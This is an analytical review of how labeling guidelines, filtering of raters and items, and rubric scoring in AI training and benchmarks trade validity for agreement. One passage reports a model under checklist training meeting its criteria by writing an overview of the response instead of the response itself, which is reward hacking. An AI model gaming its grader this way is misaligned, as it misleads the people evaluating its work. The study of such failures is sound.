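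The best clue to the cause is that raters who knew the code marked 11 of the 12 features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that they gave the item the benefit of the doubt, because a factual mistake only misdescribes the world while a wrong verdict could harm somebody. Suppose a rater thinks a dog is large with probability p. If F is the cost of wrongly saying "large" and M is the cost of wrongly saying "not large", the rater should say "large" only when

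p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accusing a dog's owner is twice as bad as the other mistake, it rises to 67%. A rater who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then answer yes if asked whether it is large, but no if asked whether it breaks the code.

Combining three features into one verdict makes the gap bigger. Suppose raters mark each feature on 10% of items when they judge facts and on 5% when they judge violations, and the features are independent. The share of items with at least one feature is then 27% (1 − 0.9³) for facts and 14% (1 − 0.95³) for violations, so a 5-point gap in each feature becomes a 13-point gap in the verdict.

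Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either feature-based labels or people's direct verdicts, then tested all of them against direct verdicts. The classifiers trained on feature-based labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. On forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

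The test favors models trained on direct verdicts, because its answer key also consists of direct verdicts. It shows what a developer loses by using feature-based labels when the aim is to predict how people would rule. If whoever wrote the code wanted it applied strictly, the feature-based labels might be closer to what they meant. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is right. The codes were also invented, and the verdicts had no real consequences. Raters might be even more lenient if their verdicts affected real people, or stricter if they were protecting someone.

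A developer of a health assistant faces the same choice. Raters could judge whether an answer about ibuprofen "omits a relevant risk", with a formula failing every answer that does, or they could judge whether the answer breaks the company's policy on unsafe advice. Almost any short answer omits some relevant risk, so the first method could fail many answers that the same raters would pass using the second.

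### Disputes that move when the task changes

A guideline could do little about any items that were ambiguous under all instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for such items in the 720 pairs of AI responses that their students judged in two formats. They counted an item as ambiguous when two raters' scores differed by at least three points. The sets of ambiguous items from the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

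That conclusion is probably too strong. Only two people judged each item, so luck must have played a large part in which items looked ambiguous. Even if the same items had been hard in both formats, different ones could have crossed the three-point threshold. The overlap of 0.25 is also higher than the 0.11 to 0.15 that chance would probably produce, given how rare large disagreements were. Some items seem harder than others whatever the format.

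Using different judges had a larger effect on which items were disputed. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived preferences from language models, by checking which of two responses was the less surprising continuation of the conversation under each model. Most pairs of models agreed at a kappa above 0.8, much more than the students did. But the items the models disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those the students disagreed on. A developer who tests a guideline on judge models would therefore find and fix different ambiguities from the ones that trouble people.

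The study varied the format and the judges but not the guideline. The deliberately vague instructions told students to rate "quality" without defining it. Pooling the labels from both formats left agreement at about 0.45, and collecting more labels would not give raters a shared definition of "quality".

### Ambiguity in written rules for AI behavior

AI companies now write long documents describing how their models should behave, and use them for training and evaluation. These are guidelines on a much larger scale, and recent studies have found that they leave a lot open to interpretation.

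In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked them whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses as problematic or unclear, compared with about 36% for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requests were designed to set two values against each other, so agreement would presumably be higher on everyday requests.

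In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the AI wrote one. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because a curriculum that leaves out two well-established theories isn't factually reliable. The spec required accuracy but didn't specify whether an omission can be inaccurate. The same question arises when an answer about ibuprofen leaves out the kidney risk.

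Shorter principles do not produce better agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude into rules and had five open models judge real conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. Some of this disagreement may be about whether such a rule applies to, say, a request for help with a spreadsheet.

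He and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from law, where courts follow known methods of interpretation. They told all five judges to use the same method, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tried 12 methods on the five rules with the most disagreement. Judges given no method disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule.

The narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts in some conversations. A developer can often make labels more consistent by imposing a method, but the added consistency doesn't show that the method was the right one.

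He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. They describe the general aim as finding the set of rules C that minimizes

(largest disagreement over all scenarios) + λ × (penalty on C)

Entropy measures disagreement and is zero when all interpreters give the same verdict, while λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty might cover length, readability or how many words have changed. Without it, the rule "every response is acceptable" would be a perfect solution, since nobody could disagree about how to apply it. Even with the penalty, the formula doesn't directly measure whether the new rule means the same as the old one. Changing "must" to "may", for example, is a tiny edit that changes what a rule requires. He et al. report that rewriting made judgments significantly more consistent, but a person still has to decide whether each new rule is acceptable.

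Some rules contradict each other whichever interpretation raters are told to use. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for conflicts between rules of equal authority. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. Under one rule, an AI asked to transform a text should change only what it was asked to change. Under another, code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code back, the AI can't follow both rules.

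Xie and colleagues warn that disagreement between models is an imperfect way to find such faults. Models may disagree because of how they were trained, even if the rules are clear. And if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, no disagreement will reveal it. Newer judge models may well agree more often than those in these studies, but that could be because they interpret rules in the same way, not because the rules are clearer.

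### Who may set the standard

One argument for stipulating a standard is that somebody always has to choose an interpretation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a rater who applies a broad principle to a particular case must interpret the principle and decide what takes priority when principles conflict. Without a guideline, each rater does this privately and differently. A written guideline at least lets other people see the chosen standard and object to it, which Röttger and colleagues count among the main benefits of prescriptive annotation.

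The defense works best when whoever writes the guideline has the authority to set the standard. A social media company, for example, may decide what it allows on its own site, and a hospital may decide that its AI must refer every question about drug interactions to a pharmacist. Labels that record whether answers follow the hospital's rule are valid measures of compliance, even if many raters think the rule is too cautious.

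An organization can set its own policies, but it can't change facts by writing a guideline. A hospital can't make ibuprofen safe for a patient by declaring it safe. So if a guideline tells raters how to interpret "true", the organization needs evidence that statements rated true under that interpretation really are true. Whether a response is "helpful" is partly a matter of policy and partly a matter of fact. A company can choose what kind of help its product offers, but it has to ask users whether the product helped them.

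The main objection is that a guideline can hide a choice between values. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An AI could try to be accurate about the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor or calm the user down. Raters who rank these aims differently will prefer different responses. If a guideline puts referral first, they will agree, but the labels will record only that one response was "better".

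Anyone who trains a model on those labels adopts the ranking, perhaps without knowing it exists. Buyl et al. warn of "alignment-washing", in which the alignment process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. He et al. note that law has safeguards that AI developers mostly lack, such as records of why legislators chose a wording and courts that review how judges interpret it.

Publishing the guideline would answer much of this objection, but not all of it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one belief to encode can exclude minorities who had no part in the choice, and being able to read the guideline does little for them. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 101 papers on subjective labeling with the methods of qualitative research and suggests giving raters more say. It recommends that raters explain their labels and add new ones, and that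 developers revise the scheme in response. This costs more and will probably lower agreement at first, but it would show developers which disagreements a guideline is about to settle.

An easier precaution is to name the label after the standard. Someone who finds answers marked "follows the hospital's 2026 referral policy" is much less likely to assume the label means the answers were correct.

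## Removing the items and raters that cause disagreement

Developers can raise agreement without changing the question by dropping items that raters disagree about, dropping raters who disagree with everyone else, or merging the votes on each item into one majority label. The labels then cover fewer items or reflect fewer people's opinions.

Researchers often combine these methods. For *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), people scored explanations of a model's predictions. The researchers dropped participants who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score. They also dropped explanations whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, which left 718 explanations. Failing attention checks is good evidence of carelessness. But an explanation that some people score 1 and others score 5 may help some readers and confuse others, and researchers can't see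 this in the remaining data.

### How dropping items changes a score

Suppose a developer tests two AIs on 100 questions. Raters often disagree about the answers to 30 of them, and 27 of those are medical or ethical. None of the other 70 questions concerns medicine or ethics. Suppose also that specialists later settle every dispute:

| | 70 undisputed questions | 30 disputed questions | All 100 |
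|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Good answers from AI A | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Good answers from AI B | 60 | 24 | 84 |

Dropping the disputed questions raises agreement from 84.5% to 95%. It also reverses the ranking of the two AIs, A and B. B leads by 84% to 75% on the full set, but A leads by 90% to 86% on the remaining questions. The new score doesn't measure performance in medicine or ethics, where the two AIs differ most.

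A developer who can't afford specialists knows only that A's full score is between 63% and 93%. Dropping the questions doesn't narrow that range, but a reader who sees only "90%" won't know about it.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a study of how researchers report their labeling work. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details from 1,603 papers and tested it on a small set that people had also read. They dropped 20 of the original 61 papers in that set because readers couldn't settle how many labeling tasks a paper contained, or because it had more than three complicated tasks. On the other 41, the model matched the final human labels (alpha 0.606) about as well as people matched each other (0.585). But the 1,603 papers presumably include many complicated ones, and the test doesn't show how well the model extracted details from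 those.

### SimpleQA and the single indisputable answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, applied this kind of selection from the start. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have "a single, indisputable answer". Question writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company.

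A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team dropped the question if the answers differed or if the second person thought it had no indisputable answer. The two people agreed on all 4,326 remaining questions by design, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality. As a better check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4%. The team examined the 56 mismatches and attributed 15 to the automatic grader and 13 to the third person's mistakes. The other 28 revealed real faults, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradicted each other, so the team estimated an error rate of about 3%.

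Wei and colleagues acknowledged that SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer, and they called it an open question whether models that do well on these also write accurate long answers.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models 3,000 factual questions, each by itself and again as part of a longer request for five related facts. Models were right both times or wrong both times on about three quarters of the facts, and more often wrong than right. Nearly all models did worse on the longer requests, where accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Accuracy on short answers is therefore somewhat informative about accuracy on long ones but tends to overestimate it. The gap may be smaller for larger models.

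In 2025 a Google team cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, explain what they removed:

| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| Shared a source with another question | 1,231 |
| Source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 |
| Overrepresented topic or type of answer | 637 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflicted | 145 |
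| Leading models all answered correctly | 73 |

Most of these removals had nothing to do with disagreement. For example, the original set had 119 near-identical questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and dropping most of them made the test more varied.

The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions made up 12% of those left at that stage, four times the original estimate of 3%, possibly because Haas and colleagues had been favoring questions that three leading models all got wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as an error, so favoring questions that models get wrong also brings in more faulty ones.

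Removing those 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, although the model hadn't changed. Haas and colleagues then repaired some of the remaining questions by replacing exact figures with acceptable ranges, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282 UN volunteers. This raised the score to 58.4 without removing any more questions. Finally, they dropped the 73 easiest questions to make the test harder, and the score fell to 55.6.

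Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the 1,000 questions correctly. That figure is weak evidence of whether the model gives good medical advice. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* lists the test's main topics as politics, science and technology, art, sports, geography, music and history, with no category for medicine or ethics. The grader also ignores extra information unless it contradicts the official answer. If a question asked for the over-the-counter limit for ibuprofen, the grader would accept an answer that gave the right limit but the wrong launch date for the drug.

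In August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, narrowed it further by telling every model to guess. SimpleQA's designers wanted to test whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge, so their scoring penalized a wrong answer more than declining to answer. But models differed greatly in how often they declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Requiring guesses makes it easier to compare what models know, but the scores no longer show which models admit that they don't know.

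### Easy comparisons and what they teach

Selecting for agreement can also affect training. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree about a pair of responses mainly when one is obviously better. A reward model trained only on those pairs would learn to detect obvious faults and little else.

They used an existing collection of 64,832 human judgments, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. One pair had split its raters 11–11, while another had a 22–0 vote. From the pairs with more than one rater, Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on each:

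- The high-agreement set had the pairs with the most agreement.
- The low-agreement set had the pairs with the least.
- The mixed set matched the spread of agreement in the original data.
- The random set ignored agreement.

On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the mixed set predicted people's choices best, and the one trained on the low-agreement set did much worse than the rest. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' rewards with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the reward model and the experts put the summaries in the same order:

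| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | **0.75** | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | **0.54** | 0.35 | 0.64 | **0.74** |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | **0.76** | 0.60 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge. Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summarizer, and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. The mixed set again did best, the low-agreement set did worst, and the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three measures.

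These results clearly show that a reward model learns little from pairs that split raters evenly. The training formula requires a winner for each pair, and an 11–11 vote doesn't produce one. The evidence that a model learns superficial lessons from high-agreement pairs is weaker. Gooding and Mansoor themselves give factual correctness as an example of a quality that needs careful human labeling, yet training on the high-agreement set gave the best results on it.

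Much of the difference between the other sets may also be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, but the random set scored 0.69 on factual consistency and the mixed set scored 0.35. With only one reward model per set, it is hard to know which differences would appear again. Word overlap is also a superficial measure of a summary's quality.

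The Bradley-Terry model gives a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from closer pairs. If a rater prefers response A with probability p, one vote provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two rewards, which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.05 for a pair where 95% of people agree. A vote on the evenly matched pair is therefore about five times as informative, but only if the developer keeps the individual votes instead of a majority label.

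### When filtering removes a point of view

Developers who filter raters usually want to remove careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that developers should check whether responses are real preferences before combining them, tested how such a filter affects judgments of harm. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

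Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, using a score of 50 as the threshold.

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix doesn't support this figure. Of 150 prompts, the label changed for 17 (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half did. The abstract's figure is close to the sum of these percentages, but only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters. Removing half the raters at random would probably change some labels too, and the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

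Li and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. They chose prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 5 to a harmless question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one may vary as much within that theme as across all themes, and so looks inconsistent. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores on average. Filtering out the others might remove the raters who paid most attention to how the prompts differed.

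Showing raters the same item twice avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

Age, race, politics, education and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were, so this filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group. But the raters it excludes tend to be more permissive, so it would still remove a point of view.

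Raters' backgrounds did have some effect on the harm scores themselves. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower scores. But traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. This is partly because most of the variation was between prompts, which a rater's background can't explain.

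*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The figures from PluriHarms suggest a more modest effect, at least on average. But a group's view can make a large difference on a few items, and a majority vote can erase it from their labels. Suppose 20% of potential raters recognize a phrase as a slur and the rest see nothing wrong with it. The majority label will be "harmful" about 6% of the time with five randomly chosen raters, and less than 0.1% of the time with 25. Adding raters makes the label more reliable, but it also makes the label less likely to reflect the minority's view.

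Filtering raters by how often they disagree with others carries a similar risk. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) describes a study of how Americans with different politics judge offensive comments. Independents agreed most with the other groups, and Democrats agreed least. A filter that removed frequent dissenters would probably remove more Democrats than independents, even if every rater had read the comments carefully.

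A safer filter relies on evidence that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, such as failed attention checks or contradictory answers to a repeated item. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, notes that majority voting is also easier to defend when raters apply a written policy instead of giving their own views. The survey found that 48 datasets used a simple majority and that 78, more than half, reported nothing about their raters' backgrounds, so people using those 78 can't tell whose views a vote or filter removed.

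### Keeping every vote

The alternative is to keep all the votes. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, one model might predict a 60–40 split and another 95–5. Both match the majority label, but only the first accurately describes what people think. Separate votes also let a developer compare groups later or change how votes are combined, which isn't possible with only a majority label.

Keeping the votes is useful only if each item has enough of them. Pandita and Homan ran simulations based on real datasets to find how many labels it takes to tell apart two models, one that matches the spread of human answers and one that is a distorted copy. For toxic comments, it took 2,500 labels when comparing majority labels, with one rater per comment, and 1,000 when comparing the full spread of votes, with 120 raters per comment.

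They conclude that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough if each item has more than ten raters. But 1,000 labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, too few to represent what people post online. The distortion was also large, and in simulations with smaller distortions, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each.

Even a full set of votes doesn't show whether people disagreed because of their values or because some were guessing, so a developer still needs repeated items or written reasons.

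Training then forces a choice, because the usual method needs one reward for each response. Suppose 60% of users want a straight answer about ibuprofen and 40% want to hear that they should ask a pharmacist. Each group rates three possible responses from 0 to 1:

| Response | Straight-answer group (60%) | Pharmacist group (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight answer only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
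| "Ask your pharmacist" only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A majority vote picks the straight answer, since 60% of users prefer it to either alternative. An average picks the response that does both. If each group rated that response 0.55 instead of 0.7, the average would also pick the straight answer. A rule that protects the less satisfied group would still pick the response that does both. Pairwise votes would be the same whether the rating was 0.7 or 0.55.

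Training on every vote doesn't avoid this choice, and it didn't make Zhang and colleagues' reward models reflect disagreement. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each user or group. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters made them much better at predicting those raters' harm scores. This could work well for tone or length, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. But if a request could harm other people, the AI can't rely only on what the user considers harmful, so the developer still has to decide whose judgment counts.

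## Splitting one judgment into a checklist

A developer can also replace "is this a good answer?" with a rubric. Raters usually agree more easily on each criterion than on the overall question. But the combined score measures the answer's quality only if the criteria cover what matters and are weighted by their importance.

### From one question to a score

Every criterion in a rubric has a weight, w, which is positive for things the answer should do and negative for faults. A rater or judge model gives each criterion a verdict, s, which is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, is

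score = (sum of w × s over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for answers about ibuprofen gives 5 points for mentioning the kidney risk, 3 for stating the daily limit and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, and subtracts 4 for encouraging the user to exceed the limit. The score is the total divided by the 10 points available, and a negative result counts as zero. An answer that mentions the kidney risk and states the daily limit, but says that exceeding the limit for a day is fine, scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

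*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different version, which gives credit for each fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same answer then scores 8/14, or 0.57. A blank answer, which scores 0 under the first formula, scores 0.29 under the second because it gets credit for not encouraging anyone to exceed the limit.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests AIs on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics that physicians wrote. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each weighted from −10 to 10 (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). GPT-4.1 judges whether responses meet each criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

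Agreement between physicians on HealthBench's criteria is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas quote HealthBench's own range of 55% to 75%, and their reanalysis gives a slightly higher figure, 77.5%. But the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two raters doing that at random would agree on 65% of cases, so the physicians' kappa is only about 0.37. These verdicts cover just 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations. The physicians also gave no overall ratings of the same answers, so we can't tell from these data whether splitting the judgment helped.

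*RubricsTree* (2026) compares the two approaches. When a judge model scored AI health advice against broad principles, its kappa with a panel of six experts was 0.43. With yes/no criteria, it was 0.79. The 0.79 measures agreement on individual criteria, so it shows that the model could apply them as experts would, but not that the criteria cover everything the experts care about.

### Rubrics as a training signal

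Developers often have language models write the rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 40,000 medical and science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model that wrote the criteria worked from a reference answer and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues then tried two ways of calculating the reward:

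- In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides each criterion separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. (The pitfalls count as met when the answer avoids the fault.)
- In implicit aggregation, the judge model sees the whole list and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation worked better overall. A small model trained with it scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than one trained on a judge model's plain 1–10 ratings, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favor models trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics, and the gain there was smaller.

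Some of the improvement came from the reference answers. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, Gunjal and colleagues got these scores:

| Training signal | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, implicit aggregation | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and both together added twelve. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones, at 34.8%.

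Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, took their checklist criteria from users' instructions. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, for example, the checklist asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. A judge model scored each item from 0 to 100, and a short program checked items such as whether a word appeared. The researchers averaged the scores, weighted by importance, and trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses.

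The model trained with checklists was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks. The share of responses meeting every constraint on FollowBench rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, the score on InFoBench from 78.1% to 84.1%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.3% to 54.6%. But the title overstates the result, because training with one conventional reward model gave a much larger gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Reward models also predicted human preferences better than checklists did, especially about safety, where both reward models tested were right at least 90% of the time and the checklists 71%.

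### Criteria nobody wrote

The result on safety may be weak because users rarely ask an AI to be safe, so a checklist drawn from their instructions may contain nothing about safety. Even careful raters can't use a checklist to score qualities it leaves out.

*Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists for medical examinations often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them. Once the doctors settle on a list, raters may apply it consistently, and the agreement statistics won't reflect the earlier disagreement.

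Reviewers can spot a bad criterion more easily than a missing one. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for legal and financial questions. When two experts used the rubrics to grade the same answers, their kappa was 0.59. An independent expert also marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and accepted 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but a reviewer who can only accept or reject listed criteria can't report missing ones. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a more useful check, in which a second clinician looks specifically for missing criteria.

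Viswanathan and colleagues discovered one omission from their checklists only during training, when their model sometimes satisfied a checklist by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They then added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly and suit its context. They also looked for omissions in advance by having small models write good and bad responses, then asking a larger model to list every way a response could fail. People rated these checklists as more comprehensive than ones written from the instruction alone (82% against 74%), but GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive (65% against 69%).

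Model-written rubrics can also include criteria that don't belong. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. This is a nonstandard term, probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is one sentence saying that ethanol dissolves more, so the model had to find most of the seven criteria elsewhere. One criterion, with a sixth of the positive weight, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work. An AI that pointed out the mistake could lose those points.

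### Criteria reworded to be checkable

Raters will agree much more often about whether an answer "mentions the emergency department" than about whether it "makes the urgency clear". But an answer that says "call an ambulance now" fails the emergency department criterion, and one that says "there's no need to go to the emergency department" passes it.

Rubrics for real questions contain similar substitutions. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 units, but recommends starting cautiously with about 150. The rubric then lists recommending about 150 units as an essential criterion. Anyone can check whether an answer does that, but a doctor who chose a different safe starting dose would fail the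 criterion.

Precise wording can also be a real improvement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians matched each criterion to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". Under a looser criterion, an answer that presented a guess as a diagnosis might have passed.

Sometimes rewording a criterion fixes one problem and leaves a smaller one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) penalizes refusals to answer. When its developers tested the judge model with blank answers, it applied the penalty on 14 of 30 items. They reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal in the text, and blank answers no longer received the penalty. An answer that avoids the question without openly refusing would also escape the penalty, although it would presumably lose points elsewhere.

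Rewording criteria can't remove most of the disagreement about them, at least in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They think much of the disagreement comes from how a particular answer fits a particular criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts, describes cases like this, where answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to the emergency department. A rater then has to decide whether implying it is enough.

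### Nine out of ten

Even a complete list of well-worded criteria can produce a bad score if the formula combines them badly. Suppose a user writes that the worst headache of their life came on within seconds, and asks how much ibuprofen to take. This can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, so the user needs emergency care. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One is "tells the user to get emergency care", and the other nine cover topics such as the dose, side effects and other medicines, so a response that never mentions emergency care can still score 90%.

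| | Criteria met | Tells the user to get emergency care? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | No | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 6 | Yes | 0.6 |

Even if raters agreed on all 20 verdicts, A would still win. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

Giving the emergency referral more weight puts B ahead only if the referral counts more than four times as much as each other criterion. If the referral has weight w and the other nine criteria each have weight 1, A scores 9 / (9 + w) and B scores (5 + w) / (9 + w). For every answer with the referral to beat every answer without it, w would have to be above 9. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, with the referral as the only essential criterion and the rest marked important, A would still win by 0.86 to 0.62. Alternatively, the developer could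 fail every answer that lacks the referral, whatever else it contains.

Implicit aggregation might avoid the problem, since a judge model that reads the whole list can give the referral more weight than everything else. But then nobody can check how much weight each criterion received, and being able to check that was one reason for splitting up the judgment.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence when the judge model gives graded scores. Suppose a model gives 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but is less confident about another and gives 0.6 when it is met and 0.5 when it isn't. Meeting the first criterion then raises the total eight times as much as meeting the second.

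### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall judgments for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or gives global ratings of how well the student did.

Two companion papers questioned the assumption that checklists were better because they were more objective. Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) distinguished objectivity, the goal of keeping personal influences out of a score, from "objectification", using strategies such as checklists to reduce error. The studies they reviewed showed that objectified methods weren't inherently more reliable, and could make the content trivial and harm how students study. The second paper, *Pitfalls in the pursuit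 of objectivity* (Norman, van der Vleuten and De Graaff, 1991), argued that the choice of method should depend on the purpose of the test.

A systematic review published in 2015 pooled results from 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks:

| Reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

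Checklists had no clear advantage even in agreement between raters, where one would most expect it. Global ratings of each candidate were more consistent from station to station. Their consistency between items is harder to interpret, because an examiner impressed by a student may give high marks for everything, which would raise consistency without making the ratings more accurate.

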